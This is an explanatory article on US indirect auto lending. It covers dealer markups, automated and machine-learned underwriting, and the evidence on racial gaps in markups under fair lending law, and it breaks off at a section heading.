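# Automated underwriting and dealer markup in indirect auto lending under US fair lending law

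## How a dealer-arranged car loan is made and priced

An indirect auto loan is a car loan that a dealer arranges and a bank, credit union or finance company then buys or funds. This is the usual way to borrow for a car in the United States. The buyer applies in the dealer's finance office, the lender quotes the dealer a wholesale interest rate, and the dealer may add to that rate before the buyer signs. Federal law forbids discrimination in credit, but the buyer sees only the final rate and the lender never meets the buyer, so it is hard to tell whether either business has discriminated and which of them should be held responsible.

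Americans owed $1.734 trillion on auto loans at the end of September 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York data cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026). The balance had grown by $21 billion in three months, according to Derby's *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (2026). Equifax's *Credit Trends Originations* (2026) reports 21.5 million new auto loans and leases in the first ten months of 2025, worth $647.4 billion, or about $30,100 each. About 3.6 million of them, one in six, went to people with credit scores below 620, whom lenders generally class as subprime.

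Figures for the share of car loans made through dealers are older and rougher. The Chicago Fed's *Evidence of Racial Discrimination in the $1.4 Trillion Auto Loan Market* (2023) estimates it at 80 percent. In *The Fast and the Usurious*, Levitin (2020) used an industry figure of 87 percent and put loans that buyers get directly from a lender at 10 to 20 percent of the market. If 80 percent still holds, dealers arranged about $1.4 trillion of the auto debt now outstanding.

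### From the finance office to the lender

Buyers discuss credit with the finance and insurance manager late in the sale, often after hours spent on the price of the car, the trade-in and the extras. The manager enters the buyer's details in a platform that links dealers to lenders, such as Dealertrack, RouteOne or, for credit unions, CUDL. The resulting file contains the application, a credit report, the amount the buyer wants to borrow, and sometimes the loan term or a check on income.

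The platform sends the file to lenders that already do business with the dealer. Most dealers work with several lenders, and some with dozens. Lenders vet each dealer beforehand, because the dealer may be liable for loans it misdescribes, and give it guidelines on the borrowers and loans they will accept. According to trade figures Levitin collected, 55 percent of new-car financing in 2018 came from "captives", finance companies owned by car manufacturers, such as Ford Motor Credit. Banks supplied 26 percent and credit unions 14 percent. Captives have a much smaller share of used-car financing, where banks and credit unions lead.

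Each lender either refuses the loan or approves it at a buy rate, the lowest interest rate at which the lender will take the loan. An approval may also set conditions, such as a limit on the loan amount or on the ratio of the loan to the car's value. A scoring model, working only from the buyer's file, usually produces the reply. The buy rate already includes the lender's charge for the risk that the buyer will not repay, so a buyer with weaker credit generally gets a higher rate.

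The dealer then picks a lender, which may not be the one with the lowest buy rate. The dealer can usually charge the buyer more than the buy rate, and lenders compete for the dealer's business, not the buyer's. Suppose one lender quotes 7 percent and lets the dealer add up to two percentage points, while another quotes 7.25 percent and lets the dealer add up to two and a half. If the manager thinks the buyer will sign at 9.75 percent, the second lender is worth more to the dealer, although the first would have been cheaper for the buyer. If the manager thinks the buyer will refuse anything above 9 percent, the dealer does better with the first lender, because its lower buy rate allows a larger markup, but the buyer pays 9 percent with either lender.

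What the dealer adds is the dealer markup, which the trade also calls dealer participation. The rate the buyer signs for is the contract rate:

contract rate = buy rate + dealer markup

Lenders quote markups in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a two-point markup is 200 basis points. Contracts between lenders and dealers typically cap the markup at 2 to 2.5 percentage points. Below the cap, the dealer sets the amount, which according to Levitin typically depends only on the finance manager's guess at what the buyer will accept. The markup does not compensate the dealer for credit risk, because the dealer usually bears none if it has described the loan truthfully.

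Buyers normally do not see the buy rate. The Chicago Fed reported that, as of January 2023, nothing required dealers to disclose the markup to their customers, and many lenders discouraged them from doing so. Levitin cites a survey in which more than 68 percent of consumers did not know that dealers mark up loans. In 2004 the Tennessee Court of Appeals held that a reasonable consumer should expect a for-profit retailer to earn something for arranging credit, though it had no evidence of what consumers actually believe. A manager may lower the markup for a buyer who objects. Buyers who arrive without an approved loan from another lender, such as a credit union, have to choose between the dealer's financing and leaving without the car.

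The buyer usually signs a retail installment contract, which is not strictly a loan. The contract covers the sale of both the car and the credit, and it names the dealer as the first creditor. The dealer immediately assigns it to the chosen lender, which collects the monthly payments from then on. Dealers want the cash quickly because they have often borrowed to stock the lot and must repay that debt as cars sell. Buy-here-pay-here lots, which sell older cars to people with poor credit, generally keep their contracts and collect the payments themselves. State law treats installment contracts and loans differently, but federal law, as Levitin described it in 2020, generally treats both as credit.

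Some buyers drive the car home before any lender has committed to the loan. This can lead to what consumer advocates call a yo-yo sale, in which the dealer calls a few days later, says the financing fell through, and asks the buyer to return the car or accept a higher rate.

The lender pays the dealer for arranging the loan. This payment, called the dealer reserve, usually includes a share of the markup, and many writers use "reserve" for the markup itself. The name dates from the 1920s, when General Motors' finance arm credited part of each buyer's interest to an account it held for the dealer, as a reserve against loans the dealer might have to buy back. Lenders later took on that risk, but the payment continued under the same name. Finance offices have traditionally earned dealers at least as much profit as the cars do.

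### What a markup costs

Take a buyer who borrows $30,000 over 72 months, close to the average size of a new auto loan or lease in the Equifax count. The lender's buy rate is 7 percent, and the dealer adds two points. Nearly all car loans have a fixed rate and level monthly payments, which follow from the standard formula

payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate (the yearly rate divided by twelve) and n the number of months.

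| | At the 7% buy rate | At the 9% contract rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $511.47 | $540.77 | $29.30 |
| Total of 72 payments | $36,826 | $38,935 | $2,109 |
| Interest | $6,826 | $8,935 | $2,109 |

The buyer pays 31 percent more interest to borrow the same $30,000 for the same car over the same six years. The difference is easy to miss in the monthly payment, which is what many buyers watch.

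How the dealer and the lender split the $2,109 depends on their agreement. Levitin puts the dealer's average share at 66 percent, which here would be about $1,392, leaving $717 for the lender. In a similar Chicago Fed example, a two-point markup on a typical new-car loan in 2021 cost the borrower more than $3,100, of which the dealer received nearly $2,200, or about 70 percent.

These sums assume that the loan runs its full term, but many loans end early. Most car loans allow early repayment without penalty. If the buyer in the example pays off the loan after two years, the markup will have cost about $1,075, roughly half the full amount. Some lenders pay the dealer's reserve month by month as the interest arrives, and others pay it in a lump sum at the start. A lender that pays at the start has to discount interest it has not yet collected. At the 7 percent buy rate, the $2,109 is worth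 $1,718 on the day of signing, and the dealer's 66 percent share of that is $1,134. That lump sum would exceed all the extra interest the lender had collected by the end of the second year.

Lenders protect themselves against early repayment with a clawback. If the buyer repays within a set period, typically three to six months, the dealer must refund the whole markup. This protection is partial because many buyers repay after that period. In the data Levitin cites, borrowers with good credit repaid 5.9 percent of loans within 120 days and another 27 percent between then and the end of the second year.

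Because the markup is a rate and not a fee, it grows with the loan, although the dealer's work stays the same. Witman (2026), in *Car payments just hit a record $787 a month*, cited data from the car-shopping company Edmunds showing that new-car loans in the third quarter of 2026 averaged $44,664 at 7 percent. On that amount, a two-point markup over a 7 percent buy rate would cost about $3,140 over 72 months. (The 7 percent that Edmunds reported is a contract rate, so it already includes any dealer markup.) A longer loan also increases the cost. On the $30,000 loan, the markup would cost the buyer about $2,511 over 84 months, compared with $2,109 over 72 months. Witman reported that 25.5 percent of financed new-car purchases now have terms of 84 months or longer.

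A higher rate also makes a loan somewhat harder to repay. Levitin cites a finding by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, that larger markups are associated with more defaults among subprime borrowers, and thinks the higher payments are the likely reason. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because dealers may charge the largest markups to people with few other places to borrow, some of whom would have defaulted even at the buy rate.

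### Two decisions and one law

The lender and the dealer each set part of the 9 percent rate in the example. The lender decided whether to approve the buyer, and at what buy rate, mostly by automated means, using the buyer's file. The dealer added the other two points, mostly on a manager's judgment after meeting the buyer. The lender can, at least in principle, record and re-run its decision, but the dealer's leaves little record beyond the markup itself. A buyer who compares contracts with a neighbor cannot tell whether the lender or the dealer made one rate higher.

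The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974, is the federal law against credit discrimination. As of December 2026, it forbids creditors to discriminate against an applicant on a prohibited basis, such as race, sex, national origin or age, in any aspect of a credit transaction, including pricing and approval. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that also examines larger lenders, writes Regulation B, the rule that implements the act. As of the same date, the act and the rule also entitle a refused applicant to an adverse action notice with the principal reasons for the refusal.

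Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant worse because of a prohibited basis. For example, a finance manager might add two percentage points to the interest rate for Black buyers and one for white buyers with the same credit, or a lender might put national origin into its scoring model. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group, and it does not require proof of intent. A lender might, for instance, let every dealer add up to two points at will, and Hispanic buyers might pay more on average as a result.

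The Chicago Fed found higher average markups for Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers than for white ones in loans made between 2008 and 2013. Whether a lender with such a gap has broken federal law depends heavily on the date, because the CFPB cut back disparate impact under Regulation B in 2026. Disparate treatment remains illegal, but a buyer who suspects it has to show that race or another prohibited basis affected the rate, usually without having seen the buy rate.

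## How automated underwriting sets the approval and the buy rate

Underwriting is the lender's decision whether to accept a loan and on what terms. Credit analysts once made all of these decisions by hand, reading each file a dealer sent. Most large auto lenders now use software for at least part of the work, and a dealer often has an answer within seconds.

In *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013) studied a large auto finance company as it adopted automated credit scoring, and estimated that scoring raised profit by roughly $1,000 a loan. About half of the gain came from turning away high-risk borrowers and half from offering more generous loans to low-risk ones. Profits also varied less across dealerships, perhaps because scoring replaced local knowledge of uneven quality.

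### From the file to the buy rate

The lender's system starts with the dealer's file, which lists the buyer's address, monthly income, housing payment and Social Security number, the car, and the proposed loan terms. The lender adds a credit report from one of the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian or TransUnion. According to *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), it often picks the bureau that covers the buyer's area best.

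The system calculates several ratios from these data. The loan-to-value ratio is the amount borrowed divided by the value of the car. A buyer who borrows $30,000 against a car worth $26,000 has a ratio of 115 percent. Ratios above 100 percent are common because buyers often finance taxes, extras or the unpaid balance on a trade-in. The payment-to-income ratio is the monthly payment divided by monthly income, so a payment of $511 on an income of $4,250 gives 12 percent. The debt-to-income ratio also counts the buyer's other debts.

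Some lenders also use alternative data, meaning information that standard credit reports leave out. Auto Finance News' *Untapped potential* reported in February 2020 that Lendbuzz, a Boston lender, used education, employment history and cash flow to assess borrowers with short American credit histories, many of them born abroad.

*Drive Auto Receivables Trust 2025-2* (2025), Santander Consumer USA's prospectus for investors in bonds backed by subprime car loans, describes a current system in detail. When a dealer submits an application, Santander's software pulls outside data such as the credit report and calculates a custom risk score. It stores the key data in a form that staff cannot alter by hand, sets a price adjusted for risk and replies to the dealer. As of September 2025, the software decided most applications without an analyst, typically in seconds.

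Fixed rules apply alongside the score. Some are knock-out rules, which lead to a refusal whatever the score, such as Santander's rejection of applicants below a minimum age. Others limit the loan-to-value ratio, the payment-to-income ratio, the length of the loan, the age and mileage of the car, and the amount financed for extras. A contract over one of these limits counts as an exception, and someone senior enough at Santander has to approve it.

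Santander refuses applicants who score below its minimum for that type of loan and car. If the score is above the minimum, Santander may approve the loan on the terms requested, approve it on condition that the dealer changes the car or the structure of the loan, or make a counteroffer with a different amount or different terms.

Santander then puts the application in a price tier, which largely determines the rate. Santander can also charge for risk by paying the dealer less than the face value of the contract. A dealer that expects to receive $19,000 for a $20,000 contract has a reason to raise the price of the car, and the interest rate would not reflect that increase. Comparing buy rates alone can therefore miss part of what a risky buyer pays.

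According to Khoei, the software refers an application to an analyst when the terms fall outside the range for automatic approval or the data are incomplete or inconsistent, as when a Social Security number does not match an address. The analyst does not see all the factors behind the software's recommendation and judges the application afresh under the lender's guidelines. An analyst may call the dealer, ask for proof of income, or require a co-applicant, a larger down payment or a cheaper car. A bankruptcy stays on a credit report for seven to ten years, but an analyst may discount it if the buyer's finances have since recovered.

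### Scorecards and machine-learned models

The score estimates how likely the buyer is to default, or stop repaying. A lender can calculate its expected loss by multiplying that probability by the balance owed at default and by the share of that balance it would not recover after selling the car.

The traditional tool is a points-based scorecard. A developer takes a large set of past loans, notes which ones defaulted, and fits a logistic regression:

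ln(odds of repayment) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here the x's are the inputs and the b's are the weights that best match the past loans. Multiplying the weights by a constant and rounding them gives points. The table shows an invented scorecard, applied to a buyer who borrows $30,000 over 72 months.

| Input | Points available | The buyer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 520 for everyone | | 520 |
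| Loan-to-value ratio | Up to 100%: 40; up to 120%: 20; higher: 0 | 115% | 20 |
| Payment-to-income ratio | Up to 10%: 35; up to 15%: 20; higher: 0 | 12% | 20 |
| Late payments in past two years | None: 45; any: 0 | None | 45 |
| Length of credit history | Over 5 years: 30; 2 to 5 years: 15; shorter: 0 | 3 years | 15 |
| Total | | | 620 |

Suppose that a score of 600 corresponds to ten repaid loans for every default, and that every 20 points doubles that figure:

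odds of repayment = 10 × 2^((score − 600) ÷ 20)

At a score of 620, the odds of repayment are 20 to 1, so the estimated chance of default is 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score 600 or higher, sends those who score 580 to 599 to an analyst, and rejects the rest. It charges 8.5 percent for scores from 600 to 619, 7 percent from 620 to 639, and 6.25 percent from 640 to 659. The lender therefore approves the buyer, who scored 620, at a buy rate of 7 percent.

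A reader can work out from this card what would change the result. If the buyer paid $4,000 down, the loan-to-value ratio would fall to 100 percent, the score would rise to 640 and the rate would drop to 6.25 percent. If the buyer's credit history were shorter than two years, the score would be 605 and the rate 8.5 percent, which adds about $1,575 over 72 months. The same change in an input changes every buyer's score by the same number of points.

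Machine-learned models generally lack this property. Boosted decision trees are a common type. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the loan-to-value ratio is above 110 percent, and attaches a number to each final group, or leaf. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the trees before it, and adds up the results:

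F(x) = F₀ + η × [T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_M(x)]

T₁(x) is the number that the first tree gives applicant x, M is the number of trees, and η is a small fraction that limits the influence of any one tree. F(x) is the logarithm of the odds of default, so the chance of default is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−F(x))).

A model with 500 trees of 16 leaves each contains up to 8,000 leaf values, while the invented scorecard has 12 point values. Size is only part of the difficulty, because the effect of one input in a tree can depend on the values of others. Suppose one tree raises the estimated risk only for buyers who have both a loan-to-value ratio above 110 percent and a credit history under two years. Another raises it only if the ratio is above 110 percent and the car is more than six years old. Paying $4,000 down does not lower the risk estimate from either tree for the buyer in the example, who has three years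 of credit history and a new car. The same payment lowers the estimate from both trees for a buyer with one year of history and an eight-year-old car. The lender can calculate the effect of a down payment on any one buyer's estimated risk by running the model twice, but the result may not hold for another buyer.

These models also tend to use more inputs. Seth Silverstein of ZestAI, a company that sells them, told Auto Finance News that a standard model may have up to 20 variables, while a machine-learned model may have 1,000 or more. CFPB examiners have since found credit models with over a thousand inputs. Many of those inputs overlap. If a model has a dozen measures of late payment, the influence of late payment may be spread so thinly across them that none looks important. This makes it harder for a lender to state accurately why it refused a buyer, or to notice that an input is acting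 as a proxy variable.

Lenders accept the difficulty because they expect better predictions. Ford Credit, which introduced a machine-learning model at the end of 2018, told Auto Finance News that its traditional models performed very well but the newer ones predicted risk better.

### How far lenders have automated

Companies that publicly sell bonds backed by car loans must file monthly data on each loan with the Securities and Exchange Commission, including whether software or a person underwrote it. Khoei used these filings to compare 23 lenders, 12 of them captives.

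Between 2018 and 2022, Capital One, CarMax, Ford Credit, Exeter Finance, Hyundai Capital, Mercedes-Benz Financial and World Omni relied almost entirely on software to underwrite loans. Ally, Honda, BMW, GM Financial, Nissan, Santander, Toyota and Volkswagen combined it with manual review. Analysts underwrote more than half of Nissan's loans, a much larger share than at GM Financial, although both lenders are captives that mainly finance new cars. Fifth Third Bank used only analysts. These differences barely changed over the five years, even during the pandemic.

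Newer disclosures come from individual companies. Santander put all new contracts through a pricing and decision platform that it had begun testing in 2021. Ally's *Annual Report 2025* lists $43.7 billion in auto lending for the year and 15.5 million applications decided, or about 42,000 a day, more than analysts could easily read one by one. Lendbuzz says on its website that its model applies the same logic to every application and that underwriters handle exceptions and uncertain cases.

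Lenders reveal less about the type of model they use. The flag in the federal filings shows only whether the underwriting was automated, so a lender flagged as automated may be using a scorecard of 20 variables or a machine-learned model with a thousand. Santander describes its score as custom and says it adjusts the score periodically to keep it predictive.

### People against a formula

The strongest evidence on what automation changes comes from an experiment at one subprime lender, which Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) analyzed in *Rise of the Machines*. From 2013 the lender randomly assigned each incoming application either to a human underwriter or to software that approved and priced the loan on its own. Jansen and colleagues report that about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states were assigned this way, and about 140,000 became loans. Dealers and buyers did not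 know about the experiment, so dealers could not steer particular applications to the underwriters or the software.

The software was simple by current standards. According to Jansen and colleagues, it combined the buyer's risk factors in an equation, with weights from a regression on default. The human underwriters used printed guidelines to sort buyers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The experiment therefore compared human underwriters to something close to a scorecard, and it does not show how boosted trees or a neural network would have done.

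Loans that the software underwrote were more profitable and defaulted less often than the human underwriters' loans. The researchers measured profit as the present value of what the lender collected, minus what it paid for the loan, divided by what it paid. Profit was 26.4 percent on the human underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the software's, a relative increase of 10.2 percent. The default rate was about 23.5 percent on the human underwriters' loans and 1.6 points lower on the software's, a relative decrease of 6.8 percent.

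Many of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated their outcomes with a separate model that combined logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. They trained it on more than 15 years of earlier loans. Given one loan that defaulted and one that did not, it would rate the defaulted loan as riskier about 71 percent of the time. Default is hard to predict even with a flexible model and a long record. On loans whose full term had passed, which needed no estimate, the software's lead in profit was almost the same, at 2.5 points.

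Some of the extra profit came from buyers, who paid interest rates that were 44 basis points higher on average on the software's loans. The average rate in the sample was about 19 percent. With borrower, car and loan characteristics held constant, the difference was 29 basis points.

The software outperformed human underwriters most where they had a reason to bend the rules. Risky loans above 125 percent of the car's value needed an exception and a higher rate. According to Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, the lender was bidding against other lenders for each contract and paid its underwriters an average of $41 per contract plus a quarterly sum tied to how their loans performed. Underwriters could win a contract more easily if the loan came in just under the limit. Human-underwritten loans bunched there, at lower rates than the software charged. The software's loans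 at that point had a default rate about 8 points lower after 36 months, and its profit advantage was 7.5 points, almost three times its overall advantage.

The software also did especially well with buyers who had poor credit and heavy debts. The table shows the extra profit on its loans, in percentage points, for buyers divided into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio.

| | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
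|---|---|---|---|
| High debt-to-income | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Medium debt-to-income | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Low debt-to-income | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

*Rise of the Machines* describes the two methods as performing similarly on low-risk, less complex loans, but the software is ahead by at least 1.77 points in every group in this table. Jansen and colleagues think people struggle to weigh many risk factors at once, especially on more complex loans. Indarte asked whether complex loans might be easier to manipulate, in which case the underwriters' pay would explain this gap too.

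The experiment did not measure whether automation widened or narrowed racial gaps in approvals or rates. Its only test involving race found that the software's profit advantage was about the same whatever the share of Black, Asian and Hispanic workers in the dealership's ZIP code. The result is little evidence of how the lender treated individual buyers, who may live far from the dealership. As Indarte pointed out, the researchers also lacked data on rejected applicants, so they could not compare who was refused.

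### When conditions changed

The loan records in that experiment ended in July 2019, as Jansen and colleagues note, so they cover only a period when the economy was stable. Khoei studied what happened to automated underwriting after the pandemic began.

Lenders tend to let software approve the strongest applications, so simply comparing those loans with the ones people approved would make the software look better than it is. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of software jumped. At Nissan's finance company, the automated share rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it rose by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. Buyers just above and just below such a score are much alike, so the underwriting method is a plausible reason for any difference in their defaults. The sample contained 179,968 new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022.

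Khoei found no significant difference between the two methods for loans made before the pandemic. Among loans made after it began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36 months.

The direction of these estimates is more credible than their size, which is very large for a sample in which 2.7 percent of loans defaulted within 36 months. Much of that size comes from the method. In the main regressions, crossing a score threshold moved only about one loan in twelve from an analyst to software, and the calculation attributes the entire difference in defaults to those loans. The difference among all loans near the thresholds was probably about one percentage point.

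A second comparison in the same study showed smaller differences in the same direction. Relative to lenders that used both methods, fully automated lenders saw default rates rise by 1.2 percentage points within 12 months and 2.6 within 36, and their interest rates rose by about 40 basis points. Defaults rose mostly among buyers with low incomes, low credit scores or high loan-to-value ratios. Khoei adjusted for location, vehicle, income and credit score, but the two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways that mattered in 2020.

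Khoei attributes the gap to the models' reliance on patterns from before the pandemic, while analysts could react at once. Relief programs had temporarily raised many credit scores, and analysts may have discounted those scores or avoided buyers in industries that were laying people off. Analysts approved smaller loans with shorter terms than the software did, but the loan records do not include their reasons. The gap narrowed in later years, in Khoei's view because lenders updated their models with newer data. Lenders with analysts shifted only about 2.6 percent of their loans to them, probably because they could not hire and train more quickly.

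The two studies are compatible. Jansen and colleagues examined subprime loans in calm years and found that the software's advantage was largest among the riskiest buyers. Borrowers near Khoei's thresholds had an average credit score of 722, and the underwriting method made little difference for them until the shock. Khoei did not test for racial disparities either.

### What automation removes and what it leaves

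Automation takes away most of the underwriter's discretion over the approval and the buy rate, including the ability to lower the rate to win a contract or to treat similar files differently from one day to the next. In the experiment, rates on the software's loans were slightly easier to predict from the characteristics of the buyer, the car and the loan. Lendbuzz argues that consistent decisions are easier to test for fair lending purposes, which is reasonable because a lender can rerun a stored file with one input changed. But the loss of discretion can hurt a buyer whose circumstances an underwriter would have taken into account.

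Khoei cites research finding that automation reduced discriminatory practices in credit decisions, while Indarte cites research finding that algorithmic lending can worsen racial disparities. Neither body of research settles whether automation reduces discrimination in car loans.

Staff still approve exceptions to the software's decisions, and a dealer unhappy with Santander's reply can submit a new deal structure or talk to the lender directly. Santander may also ask for proof of income, employment or residence before it buys a contract. How much proof it asks for depends partly on the risk it assigns to the dealer, so two buyers with the same score can face different requirements at different dealerships.

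Bias can also enter through the data. Lenders observe repayment only on loans they made. If a lender's analysts used to refuse creditworthy applicants from a particular group, its records contain few of the loans that would have shown those refusals were mistaken. A model fitted to those records can repeat the old pattern even though it applies one rule to everyone. An input such as education or address may have a similar effect if it is closely linked to race or national origin.

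Automating the buy rate does not limit the dealer's markup. About a third of the loans in the experiment carried no markup, and the software's profit advantage on those loans was 3.0 points, so the advantage did not depend on markup.

Markups may also affect later buy rates. Levitin thinks the higher payments cause some defaults. If so, and if dealers charge some groups larger markups, the lender's records will show more defaults in those groups, and a model fitted to those records may rate similar buyers as riskier. A developer can reduce the problem by accounting for the markup when fitting the model, if the lender has recorded it.

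## How dealers set the markup and who pays more

Once the lender's software returns a buy rate, the finance manager decides how much to add. The manager knows what each lender offered and how large a markup each one allows, and has seen the buyer's credit, income and trade-in. The buyer usually knows the price of the car and the monthly payment. Lanning (2021), in *Testing Models of Economic Discrimination*, cites a survey in which 61 percent of consumers did not know the annual percentage rate on their own car loan. The manager has to guess the highest markup the buyer would accept.

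### Why zero and the cap are the commonest markups

Lanning sets out the dealer's choice as a simple model. Most lenders pay the dealer a small flat fee for a loan with no markup, and a share of the markup otherwise. If the markup is higher than the buyer will accept, the buyer may borrow elsewhere, and the dealer loses both the markup and the fee. The buyer may also walk out, and then the dealer loses the profit on the car as well. Let L be the manager's estimate of the buyer's limit, C the lender's cap, and f the markup that would earn the dealer as much as the flat fee. The most profitable choice is then:

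- no markup, if L is at or below f
- a markup of L, if L is between f and C
- a markup of C, if L is at or above C

In the earlier example of a $30,000 loan, the dealer's share of a two-point markup was worth about $1,134 at signing. The flat fee is much smaller. Cohen (2006), in *Imperfect Competition in Auto Lending*, puts it at $125 on average for loans from 1993 to 2004, which equals the dealer's earnings from a markup of about 22 basis points on this loan. So a manager who thinks the buyer would accept only 15 basis points adds no markup and takes the flat fee, while one who thinks the buyer would accept 120 adds 120. Buyers who would accept two points or more all get two, because the cap is two points. Many buyers are in this group, since people who do not know that a markup exists have little reason to object to it.

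Actual markups fit this account fairly well. Baines and Courchane (2014) analyzed 8.2 million contracts from 2012 and 2013 for *Fair Lending*, a study commissioned by a lenders' trade group. About 30 percent were special offers subsidized by carmakers, which dealers generally cannot mark up. Of the rest, 23 percent had no markup and 32 percent had a markup of 151 to 200 basis points. In the loans Lanning studied, the two most common markups were zero and two percentage points for both Black and white borrowers.

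The manager's incentives can differ slightly from the dealership's. Lanning notes that sales quotas may push a manager to close quickly instead of pressing for a higher markup, and that some pay plans may reward markup less once it reaches a certain total. Markup can be a large source of income for the dealership; a dealer who testified for the defense in a 2005 trial over loans from Primus, a Ford subsidiary, said it made up 20 percent of the dealer's income.

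Lenders that try to end dealer markup alone risk losing dealers' business. According to Cohen, Nissan's finance company replaced the markup in November 1992 with a flat payment based on the buyer's credit tier, the loan amount and the term, because it had found that larger markups were associated with more defaults. Dealers rejected the program and immediately took a significant amount of business elsewhere.

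Dealership managers can also influence the buy rate. In a small audit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, which sent matched white and nonwhite testers to dealerships in Virginia, a finance officer told a white tester with a credit score of 706 that "a little bit of begging" might get the lender to grant the rate for a score of 720 (quoted in Butler, Mayer and Weston 2021, *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*). Managers can also use their discretion against the buyer. Nissan's finance company once capped markups at three points for every credit tier except the middle one, where it allowed five. Cohen found that dealers had moved 2.3 percent of white customers and 4.0 percent of Black customers into that tier from a better one and then charged them more than three points, so those customers paid both a higher buy rate and a larger markup.

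### The class-action records

The earliest large body of evidence comes from lawsuits that Black and Hispanic borrowers brought against auto lenders from 1998 onward. The lenders had to hand over more than 20 million customer records from 1993 to 2004. Lenders did not record race, so the plaintiffs matched borrowers to driver's license files from 14 states that recorded it and to some California birth certificates. This identified the race or ethnicity of at most about half the customers. Cohen, an expert for the plaintiffs, compared average markups at five finance companies owned by carmakers.

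| Lender | Loans made | Black borrowers with a markup | White borrowers with a markup | Average markup, Black | Average markup, white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | 1993–2000 | 71.8% | 46.7% | $970 | $462 | $508 |
| General Motors | 1999–2003 | 53.4% | 28.2% | $656 | $244 | $412 |
| Primus | 2001–2004 | 61.8% | 41.1% | $862 | $475 | $387 |
| Ford | 1994–2003 | 48.5% | 30.9% | $684 | $337 | $347 |
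| Honda | 1999–2003 | 43.3% | 22.2% | $557 | $227 | $330 |

Part of each gap exists because Black customers received fewer of the carmakers' subsidized loans. Among loans with a markup, Black borrowers still paid $239 to $362 more.

Some of these lenders did not cap markups for part of the period, and a small number of buyers paid most of the markup dollars. At General Motors' finance company, the tenth of customers with the largest markups paid 64 percent of the total. One of its customers paid 14.75 points over a buy rate of 9.25 percent, which cost $26,288. At Ford's finance company, Black borrowers were 11.6 percent of the customers whose race was known, but 38.2 percent of the 500 customers with the largest markups. After the company introduced a three-point cap in November 2002, its average gap fell from $418 to $192.

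The racial gap in markup depends heavily on what the comparison holds constant. Black borrowers at Nissan's finance company in Maryland paid an average of $792 more in markup than white borrowers. Black borrowers tended to take larger and longer loans, on which the same markup rate costs more, and adjusting for that reduced the gap to $645. Also controlling for the buy rate, credit tier, date, dealer and whether the car was new reduced it to $246. Much of the last reduction came from controlling for the dealer, because Black buyers more often went to dealerships that charged everyone higher markups.

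The lenders' experts proposed other explanations, and Cohen tested several against the loan records:

- *Harder loans take more of the dealer's time.* Nissan's finance company counted how often a dealer resubmitted an application. On loans that went through without any resubmission, Black borrowers paid $943 and white borrowers $425.
- *Black borrowers repay early, so the markup is never collected.* On open Honda loans, Black and white borrowers had made almost the same number of payments.
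- *Black borrowers get a better price on the car in exchange.* At Honda, the more the dealer made on the car, the larger the markup tended to be, and Black buyers were overrepresented among the most profitable sales.

Honda's records also provide evidence on automation, because its finance company had two expedited approval programs. Loans approved through them had smaller markups and a smaller racial gap, but the gap remained. Excluding programs that allowed no markup, Black borrowers approved through InstaApprove, the program with the smaller markups, paid an average markup of $522, while white borrowers paid $319. On loans outside both programs, the averages were $1,154 and $805.

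Cohen worked for one side, but the strongest opposing analysis he describes is weak. Janet Thornton, an expert for Nissan's finance company, wanted to control for more than 120 variables and analyze each dealer separately. She reported no significant racial difference, but some of her regressions had 34 loans and 30 explanatory variables. With so few loans per variable, even a large gap could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

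### The CFPB's loan data

Lanning, a Chicago Fed economist who previously worked at the CFPB, used the agency's examination records on more than 7.5 million indirect loans made between 2008 and 2013. The lenders together typically held over 20 percent of the market. Lanning left out carmakers' subsidized loans, borrowers with credit scores below 620, and loans with markup caps below two points. Dealers marked up 73 percent of the remaining loans, and the average markup was 1.12 percentage points.

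These lenders did not record race either, so Lanning estimated it from surnames and addresses using BISG. The average markup was higher than white borrowers' by 0.213 percentage points for Black borrowers, 0.183 for Hispanic borrowers and 0.105 for Asian borrowers. On the $30,000 loan above, 0.213 points costs about $221 over 72 months. According to the Chicago Fed, the most common markup was zero for white borrowers and the full two points for Black borrowers.

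The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), the trade group that commissioned the Baines and Courchane study, overstated Lanning's figures tenfold. AFSA's *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) gives the gaps as 2.1, 1.8 and 1.1 percentage points. An average gap of 2.1 points would be larger than the maximum markup most lenders allow.

The gap for Black borrowers varied widely by region. It was 0.399 points in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, and 0.326 points in the states around the Great Lakes from Ohio to Wisconsin. The gap for Hispanic borrowers in those Great Lakes states was 0.493 points. In the Mountain states, Black and white borrowers paid about the same. On the Pacific coast, including Alaska and Hawaii, Black borrowers paid 0.122 points less than white borrowers.

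Lanning also checked whether white buyers bargain better. For each make, model, year and region, Lanning ranked buyers by the price they paid. Black and white buyers paid almost the same prices, and the average markup hardly changed from the cheapest quarter of deals to the most expensive. Borrowers' credit and the type of car did not account for the racial gap either.

### Prejudice, guesswork or fewer alternatives

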